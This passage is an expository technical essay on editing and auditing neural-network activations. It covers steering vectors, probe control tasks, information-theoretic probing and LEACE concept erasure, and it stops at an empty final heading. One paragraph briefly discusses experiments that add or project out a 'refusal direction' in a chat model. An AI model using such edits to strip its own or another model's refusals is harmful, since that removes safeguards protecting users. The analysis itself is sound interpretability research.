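# Expressiveness and Auditability of Edits to a Neural Network's Internal Activations

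## What an internal edit is and what it means to audit one

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, that later layers use. Researchers can pause the computation partway, change the activation, and run the remaining layers on the changed numbers. Some do this to find out what the numbers represent, and others to change what the network does. The change can be simple, such as adding the same vector to every activation, or complex, such as passing each activation through a second neural network. Complex edits can make changes that simple ones cannot, but they are harder to check, because a second network with enough capacity to make a precise change also has enough capacity to do many other things.

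### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token position at every layer. Each activation is a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, transforms the activation at each position separately. Both add their output to the activation they received. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running sum:

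h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input tokens and each later term is the output of one component. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each component takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream, where it stays unless a later component cancels it.

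An edit is a function g that takes the activation h at a chosen layer and returns a replacement, h' = g(h), which the next layer receives instead of h. This adds the term g(h) − h to the running sum, alongside the terms from the attention and MLP components. Nothing in the sum distinguishes the added term from the model's own, so the rest of the network processes them all in the same way.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard and soft causal interventions. A hard intervention fixes a variable to a constant, while a soft one replaces the rule that computes the variable with another rule. The paper also defines a more general operation that builds a new rule from the old one. An edit h' = g(h) is generally an operation of this last kind, because the model still computes h and g acts on the result.

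### From one vector to a transformer block

A researcher picks or trains g from a class of functions, and a larger class makes the edit more expressive. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and finds that the most popular edit is the simplest, h' = h + αv, which adds a fixed vector v scaled by a strength α. A common choice of v is the difference-in-means vector, which is the mean activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the mean on examples that do not.

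A rank-one affine map moves h along one direction by an amount that depends on h's component along that direction or another. The best-known case subtracts from h its component along v, so the step is as large as that component. A full affine map, h' = Ah + b, multiplies h by a whole matrix, so it can rotate, stretch and mix all of h's directions at once. Wehner and colleagues describe versions that give one group of activations the mean and covariance of another.

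Beyond affine maps, the displacement can vary nonlinearly with h. A kernel map uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are, to compare h with stored reference activations. It computes the displacement from these scores, so different regions of activation space move differently. A small neural network learns such a rule without stored references. A transformer block adds attention, which lets the edit at one token depend on the tokens before it.

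| Function class | Typical form | Numbers to fit at width 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | h + v | 2,304 |
| Rank-one affine map | h + u(w·h + c) | 4,609 |
| Full affine map | Ah + b | 5,310,720 |
| Kernel map | h + Σ k(h, hᵢ)aᵢ | 2,304 per reference activation |
| Neural network with 64 hidden units | h + W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | 297,280 |
| Transformer block | attention and MLP over the whole sequence | 97.6 million in one published editor |

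The last figure comes from FLAS, the flow-based editor that Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained for Gemma-2-2B in *Beyond Steering Vector*. FLAS has about 42,000 times as many parameters as a single vector. That comparison is a little unfair, because FLAS takes a description of the desired concept in words, and they trained it on some 16,000 concepts. Separate vectors for all of those concepts would contain about 37 million numbers.

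Parameter count is a rough guide to expressiveness. The 64-unit network in the table is about an eighteenth the size of the full affine map, yet it can apply different rules to two regions of activation space, which no affine map can do. It also cannot reproduce most affine maps, because apart from a constant shift it moves activations along at most 64 directions. The classes are therefore ordered by the kinds of function they allow, and a particular small network is not necessarily more expressive than a particular large matrix.

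### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers started with vectors partly because vectors take little compute, and partly because they believed the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, connect its appeal to a 2013 finding that the step from "king" to "queen" in word vectors is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the hypothesis into the claims that combining concepts corresponds to adding their vectors and that the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. If both hold, and v is a concept's direction, then adding αv to the activation strengthens the concept by a known amount, subtracting the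 component along v removes it, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is enough to detect it. Edits would then need nothing more expressive than a rank-one map.

The strong version, that networks represent all concepts as directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week around a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, layer, concept and dataset.

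Their survey also gives a good reason to be cautious about concluding that a concept needs a nonlinear tool. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when telling black discs from white, but 99 percent at the fourth layer when telling the current player's discs from the opponent's, so the information was linear under a different description.

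An edit that can't be made by adding one fixed vector may not need a neural network either. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector moves every day forward by one. A rotation, which is an affine map, can do this.

Even within the linear picture, "the direction" can mean more than one thing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment on a vector that governs whether a chat model refuses a request. The experimenters added the vector to activations, an edit that depends on its length, and separately projected it out, an edit that depends only on its orientation. Both edits worked, and the experimenters reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations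 but point out that they rest on different assumptions about what the vector is, so success with one supports the other less than calling both "the refusal direction" would imply.

### Four questions for an audit

Auditing an edit means answering four questions. Did the target change? Did anything else change? Could the model have produced the resulting activation on ordinary input? And did the edit itself produce the effect that the researcher credits to the model?

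An edit's completeness is how fully it changes the encoding of its target. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. If the probe succeeded before the edit and does no better than guessing afterwards, the concept seems to be gone, though a stronger probe might still detect it. A probe also detects only correlation. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, it can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, so an edit may change everything the probe detects without changing the model's behaviour. An edit can also change behaviour while leaving part of the encoding intact. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that reliably steers refusal may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

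Off-target selectivity is how little an edit changes the encoding of other properties, and how an auditor can check it depends heavily on the edit's function class. Adding a fixed vector v moves every activation by the same amount and leaves components at right angles to v unchanged, so the auditor knows the whole change in advance. A full affine map moves each activation h by (A − I)h + b, and linear algebra still gives a complete account of which directions move and how far. No comparable account is available for an edit computed by a neural network of useful size, so the auditor has to run it on examples and observe the changes. Even simple edits have side effects. Wehner and colleagues report that vectors for different concepts interfere when researchers add several at once. The exact account of a vector's effect also ends at the edited layer, because everything downstream is nonlinear.

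An edited activation may also be unlike anything the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines an edited activation that is supposed to represent a class K as divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that inputs of class K produce at that layer. The danger is that the edit activates what the paper terms a hidden pathway, a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but influences behaviour when the edit activates it. The output then changes as the researcher hoped, but through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. This problem is not limited to expressive edits. A fixed vector with a large enough α will push any activation out of its normal range, while a flexible edit could in principle learn to stay inside it.

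The remaining question, whether the edit itself performed the computation credited to the model, matters more as edits become more expressive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied alignment maps, which are invertible functions that re-express an activation so that certain coordinates represent the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back to an activation and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights and reached 100 percent accuracy on a task that requires picking out the right name in a sentence. The models had no algorithm for the task, so the score reflects what the maps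 learned in training. One way to detect this is a control task, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones.

### Proofs and tests

An auditor can answer some of these questions by proof and others only by test. A proof about erasure covers every probe in a stated class, where a probe is any function used to predict the concept from the activation. This includes probes that nobody has trained. For example, LEACE erases a concept with an affine map, and it is proven that no affine probe can then predict the concept better than the best constant guess. A test covers only the probes that someone trained, on the data they used, so a different probe or dataset can overturn its result.

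However, the proof covers only the class of predictors it names. Suppose a concept shows up in only one coordinate, which is 0 when the concept is absent and +1 or −1 with equal chance when it is present. The two groups have the same mean, so no affine predictor beats a constant guess under squared-error loss. Yet squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The next layer of the edited model contains an MLP, which can closely approximate a square, so a guarantee against affine predictors does not extend to the edited network. To rule out every predictor, the edit would have to make the activation statistically independent of the concept, which is a far stronger condition than equal means.

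Proofs can also show that a kind of evidence is uninformative. Besides running experiments, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm. If those assumptions hold, no amount of testing with such maps can distinguish a right hypothesis from a wrong one.

### Explaining a model and controlling it

How much each audit question matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Geiger and colleagues want to explain the network with a simple algorithm that is faithful to what it computes. Others want to control the network's behaviour, for example to keep a chatbot polite or make it decline dangerous requests. Achieving one of these aims does not ensure the other. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher can identify a mechanism, confirm it causally and still fail to control the behaviour, for instance because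 other components compensate when one is disabled.

Someone who wants to control a model can often accept an edit that supplies the behaviour itself. If a large editor produces the politeness and the model's other abilities survive, they have what they wanted, although the editor is a second model that needs its own vetting. But the same edit fails as an explanation of the model, because the experiment shows only a property of the editor.

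In practice, people build an edit to control a model and then draw conclusions from it about how the model works. Jin and colleagues designed FLAS to control text, but they also take the curved paths along which it moves activations, which differ from token to token, as evidence about the geometry of the model's activation space. The paths may curve because the model's representations do, or because the training loss did not penalize curvature, and we cannot tell which from the quality of the steered text.

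## Control tasks and the dispute over complex probes

Researchers faced the same ambiguity with probes several years before FLAS. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations with 97 percent accuracy. The model may have computed the parts of speech, and the probe only reads them off. Or the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

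### Random labels for each word

Their remedy is to train the probe a second time, on labels that the model cannot have learned. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and with English text in which annotators had given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they assigned each distinct word one tag at random, keeping each tag about as common as it is in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then carries that tag, so if "run" is assigned "adjective", it is labelled an adjective in every sentence. They trained a probe of the same design on the same activations with the random tags, and tested it on held-out sentences.

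Because a word keeps its random tag, a probe can do well on new sentences by recognizing the word and recalling the tag. (With a fresh draw for every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on new text, however large it was.) The best achievable score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus chance on the rest. The control-task selectivity of a probe is then

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

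which has nothing to do with the off-target selectivity of an edit. For ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and Liang report these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

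Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Almost all of the extra capacity went into memorizing, and the small gain on real tags may also come from memorizing. Using a linear probe doesn't rule this out, since it still learned 71 percent of an arbitrary labelling. Small hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights helped restrain the MLPs on this task, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not.

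The results were less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) got 89.0 percent and an MLP got 92.3. But the MLP scored 93.0 on the control version, so its selectivity was negative. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the bilinear probe reached 91.0 percent and the best MLP 92.8. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo. The 1.8-point gap is fairly weak evidence for that, given how well the MLPs memorize.

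They also used selectivity to question a comparison between layers. Linear probes tag words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they are more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the probes are more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to recognize.

### The case for the most accurate probe

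Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the representation R and the label T, which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the labels and H(T|R) is the entropy that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe q has a measurable cross-entropy H_q(T|R), its average loss on held-out data. This equals H(T|R) plus a term, never negative, for how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. So

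I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view a researcher should always use the best probe available. The question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task is a false dichotomy, because information-theoretically the two are the same thing.

The second, more damaging step of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, by which applying a function to data can't increase the information the data carry about anything else. A network's activations R are a function of the sentence S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption, then the activations also determine the sentence, and the two quantities are equal. The activations of BERT, a widely studied 2018 language model, therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw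 text. A perfect probe would measure the same amount in any network that gives different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, they argue, yet knowing a language involves a lot of memorizing. They also interpret the probes' errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did less often, and suspected that the MLP was combining features the model keeps apart. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the remedy for misleading errors is a better probe.

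Their own experiment shows a practical limit of the theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Since BERT's activations determine the word, BERT must carry at least as much information about the word's tag as fastText does. But the estimate was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, even though they picked the best of 50 MLPs for each estimate. With a finite dataset, the probes could not extract all the information that BERT contains in theory. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) builds on the same formulation, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes the resulting decomposition, in which a probe's loss equals the label entropy, minus the mutual information, plus the probe's own error. A researcher sees only the total, so a high loss may mean that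 the information is missing or that the probe failed to find it.

Pimentel and colleagues grant that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge others to define "ease of extraction" properly. I would argue that this concession matters more than the theorem if the question is only about text. For a network, ease of extraction matters because later layers also have limited capacity.

### Measuring ease of extraction

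Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations by the length of a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels to which it gives high probability take few bits to send. But Bob also needs the probe, which adds to the message's length.

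One way to account for the probe is the online code. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

where θᵢ are the probe's weights after i blocks. A probe that learns the task from a few examples gives a short code. The alternative is the variational code, which charges for the weights directly:

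L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe.

Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for real tags and 91.9 percent for random ones, while the variational codes were 85 and 470 kilobits long. On the word-embedding layer below it, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7), but the code for the random tags was still much longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Variational training also prunes units the probe doesn't need. The probe for the first contextual layer kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each hidden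 layer for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Researchers therefore no longer have to set the probe's capacity by hand, but they still have to choose the prior, and a different prior can favour different probes.

A recent descendant of this measure addresses training more generally. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, take the online codelength and subtract what the finished model would still need to encode n new examples:

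EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on each example before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average test loss. The difference is the usable structure that the parameters gained from training. Labels drawn at random for each example give a value near zero, because nothing learned from them helps on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would give a higher value, because each word keeps its tag in the test text. Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. This is the same question as in the probing dispute, but applied to the whole model instead of a probe. Their paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, and a companion paper reports experiments.

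Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, decline to merge accuracy and complexity into one message length. They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both counts, the Pareto frontier. For linear probes they measure complexity by the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, ‖W‖_* = Σᵢ σᵢ(W), the sum of its singular values, and vary it through a penalty λ in the training objective:

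−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ|hᵢ) + λ‖W‖_*

For MLPs they use the accuracy a probe reaches on its own training set after they shuffle the labels. If a*(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most c, and complexity runs from 0 to 1, a representation's overall score is the area under the frontier:

hypervolume = ∫₀¹ a*(c) dc

This exposes a flaw in caring only about simplicity. A very simple probe can't use much beyond a word's identity, so by that standard the best representation is often a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate per word and contains no linguistic analysis. When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The task itself seems to be the problem, since a lookup table gets 86 percent of English tags right. On full dependency parsing, where the probe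 must recover the grammatical structure of a sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. So the near-tie between linear and MLP probes in Hewitt and Liang's table comes from a task that left little for a more expressive probe to find.

Another proposal changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much an observer restricted to V can learn about Y from X:

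H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The first line is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V achieves, and ∅ means predicting without seeing X. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, processing X can increase I_V, although it can't increase mutual information. For example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text does, but a reader who can't break the cipher can learn the topic only from the decrypted text.

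In the earlier example, the coordinate is 0 without the concept and ±1 with it. Suppose the concept is present half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The best weight for logistic regression on that coordinate is zero by symmetry, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the probe family can square the coordinate first, the usable information is the full 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit for both families.

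Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this definition to answer the information-theoretic objection. They agree that the data-processing inequality makes mutual information uninformative about a network, and conclude that mutual information was never the goal. The choice of V becomes a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and linear and MLP probes test different hypotheses. They also give the probe a baseline B, such as the word's embedding, and measure what the representation adds:

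I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

If ELMo's first layer led only because it made words easier to recognize, its lead should vanish once the probe is given the word. Without the word, the first layer beat the word embedding by 0.20 bits and the second layer beat it by 0.16. With the word, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02 but remained. Voita and Titov's codelengths also favour the first layer, so Hewitt and Liang's higher selectivity for the second layer was a poor guide to which layer encodes parts of speech better.

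However, the definition of usable information does not specify how large V should be. It uses the best predictor in V and ignores how much data a probe needs to find it. With a large enough V, usable information therefore reduces to mutual information, and the original objection applies again. Description length does account for the data needed, because a rule that takes many examples to learn makes the message longer.

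### What a control task measures

The original argument for control tasks relied on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags, so accuracy on them measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared a linear probe and an MLP with a method that gives the model the probing question as text, after a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens. They ran all three on the pretrained model and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

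| Method | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Resetting the model lowered accuracy on random tags by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for the prefix, so this accuracy does not depend only on the probe. Two standard checks give conflicting answers about which method to trust. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, which suggests that it learns the task by itself, yet on the reset model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent).

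Hewitt and Liang's figures fit this finding. The linear probe's score on random tags (its accuracy minus its selectivity) is 75.7 percent on an untrained recurrent network fed with ELMo's trained word embeddings, 71.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent on its second. To recall a word's random tag, the probe must recognize the word, and some representations make that easier than others. Low selectivity can therefore come from a powerful probe or from activations in which words are easy to tell apart. It is still fair to compare two probes on the same activations, so the contrast between linear and MLP probes on ELMo stands, but comparisons of selectivity across layers or models are much less reliable.

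### Complex probes on recent models

For many properties of current language models, extra probe capacity changes little. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear and two-layer MLP probes for misconceptions on two datasets. The MLP did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons on the smaller dataset, which has 565 examples. It did better in all 12 on the larger one, which has 15,384, but by at most 0.032 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The reversal suggests that when a nonlinear probe shows no advantage, the reason may sometimes be too little data rather than a lack of nonlinear structure. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions.

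Recent work also adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning will yield a correct answer when patched into the model. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that a probe can learn only how often activations at that position succeed.

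*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that a probe for character counts needs no control task if the test words never occur in training, since memorized labels are then useless. This is right about memorization, but a probe could still read the letters from the activation and count them itself, so the paper also relies on keeping its probes very simple.

The most expressive probe in use is a second language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied "verbalizers", language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. On a standard benchmark, a fine-tuned verbalizer averaged 64 percent with activations from Llama 3, and the same model also averaged 64 percent when given only the input text. They then taught the target model invented attributes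 of invented people. Verbalizers that had not seen those facts got none of them right. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer had learned the facts, and the fine-tuned version still answered 12 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Guessing probably explains part of that, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but an observer who saw only the answers could easily have credited the target model with knowledge it did not have.

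### From probes to edits

Trained edits have the same capacity problem as probes. With enough parameters, an edit may fit its labels or target outputs whether or not the model represents anything relevant. The perfect score that Sutter and colleagues obtained on models with random weights parallels an MLP learning 93 percent of the random tags. Researchers can run control tasks on edits too.

A probe's prediction goes to the researcher, so the probe can succeed using information that no later layer uses. An edit's output is a new activation that goes to the rest of the model, and it affects behaviour only if those layers respond to it. In terms of usable information, the researcher chooses V for a probe, while for an edit the remaining layers are already fixed. This makes imitation somewhat harder for an edit. A probe can output a memorized answer directly, but an edit has to write the answer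 in a form that later layers will pass on. The edit can learn that form, though, if the researcher trains it on the model's outputs. Mutual information doesn't help here, because any invertible edit leaves it unchanged, however much the behaviour changes.

Edits can also work where decoders fail to recover the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten combinations of model and task, the vectors steered the model although the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into word predictions, could not recover the answer. Two-layer MLP probes recovered it in five of the ten. No decoder recovered it in the other five, so using these decoders to decide where an edit could work would have wrongly ruled those out. A control task with randomly reassigned answers also exposed six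 false positives among the MLP results.

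## Affine concept erasure and what its proof guarantees

To erase a concept with an affine edit, a researcher collects activations with known concept labels and fits g(h) = Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector, so that no affine probe can predict the labels from g(h). One calculation shows how well any affine probe could predict the labels, whereas a control task tests only the probes that the researcher trained.

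### Linear guardedness

The label z of an activation h is a vector with a 1 in the position of h's class and 0 elsewhere. An affine predictor computes scores Mh + c, and a constant predictor gives every activation the same scores. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, which researchers normally use to train probes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), where a concept is guarded if the usable information about it is below a threshold ε for a chosen family of predictors.

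Belrose and colleagues proved that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every coordinate of z. The proof goes through the class means. For coordinate i of the activation and class j,

Cov(h_i, z_j) = P(class j) · (E[h_i | class j] − E[h_i])

so the covariances are all zero if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

Equal class means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within one class, an affine predictor's average loss is therefore at least the loss of its average prediction, which is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, that prediction is the same for every class, so the lower bound is the loss of a constant predictor and the affine predictor can't beat the best constant.

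For the converse, suppose that the best constant predictor is optimal under cross-entropy. It predicts each class j with its overall frequency p_j. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights for class j, taken at zero weights, is

E[(p_j − z_j)h] = −Cov(h, z_j)

If this were not zero, a small step in the weights would lower the loss, and the constant would not be optimal.

Let C be the cross-covariance matrix Cov(h, z) before the edit. An affine edit with matrix P changes the cross-covariance to PC, so it achieves linear guardedness if and only if PC = 0. A blog post on oracle LEACE by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows that C is a multiple of the difference-in-means vector δ when the concept is either present or absent. An affine edit therefore erases such a concept if P sends δ to zero.

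### The LEACE eraser

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine map that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change E‖g(h) − h‖². With μ the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula is

g(h) = h − W⁺ΠW(h − μ), where W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺

and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if one exists. W whitens the centred activation, meaning that it transforms the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Π then projects onto the columns of WC, which span the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from h.

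LEACE makes the smallest change under every norm that comes from an inner product, so a researcher who cares more about some directions than others gets the same eraser. This is because the problem splits into a separate regression for each coordinate of h. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and the eraser can't use those that covary with the concept. Since whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, the best approximation drops these and keeps the weights on the rest. The solution for one coordinate of h doesn't affect the others, so their relative importance doesn't matter. However, LEACE is the smallest edit only among affine maps and only on average over the fitting data, and the proof doesn't cover how much the model's output changes.

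For a concept that is present or absent, and with invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

g(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The matrix applied to h in the subtracted term has rank one. The edit moves every activation along δ, by an amount that depends on the activation's component along Σ⁻¹δ.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and there are four of them, two for concept value +1 and two for −1:

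| Concept | Activation | After LEACE | After deleting x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so δ = (4, 0) and any eraser must send the first axis to zero. The coordinates have variances 5 and 1 and covariance 1, which gives δᵀΣ⁻¹ = (1, −1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4. LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate and maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Every point moves by 2, so the mean squared change is 4.

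Deleting the first coordinate also makes the class means equal, but the squared changes are 9, 1, 1 and 9, an average of 5. LEACE has a smaller average because x₁ is x₂ plus twice the concept value. The x₂ part is unrelated to the concept, and LEACE can restore it from the second coordinate.

Deletion is an orthogonal projection, which sends each point to the nearest point on the remaining axis. Earlier work assumed that erasers should have this form. Belrose and colleagues use a similar four-point example to show that this assumption is mistaken, because guardedness determines what P must delete but not where P sends everything else.

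In this example, x₂ is independent of the concept, so the edited points for the two concept values coincide and no reader of any kind can tell them apart. In general, LEACE only makes the means equal.

### When the label is known

LEACE can edit a new activation without knowing its label. If the label is available, oracle LEACE makes a smaller change. It subtracts the part of h that a linear regression on the label predicts. For a concept present in half the examples, this means subtracting δ/2 when the concept is present and adding δ/2 when it is absent.

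EleutherAI warns that this edit can make the concept easier to recover by nonlinear means. Suppose one coordinate is 1 in half of the activations with the concept and in a quarter of those without it, and 0 otherwise. The means are 0.5 and 0.25, so the edit subtracts 0.125 from activations with the concept and adds 0.125 to those without it. The first group now has the values −0.125 and 0.875, and the second has 0.125 and 1.125. The means are equal, but each value identifies the label. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept in this way, by the data-processing inequality, because its output depends only on h.

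### INLP and RLACE

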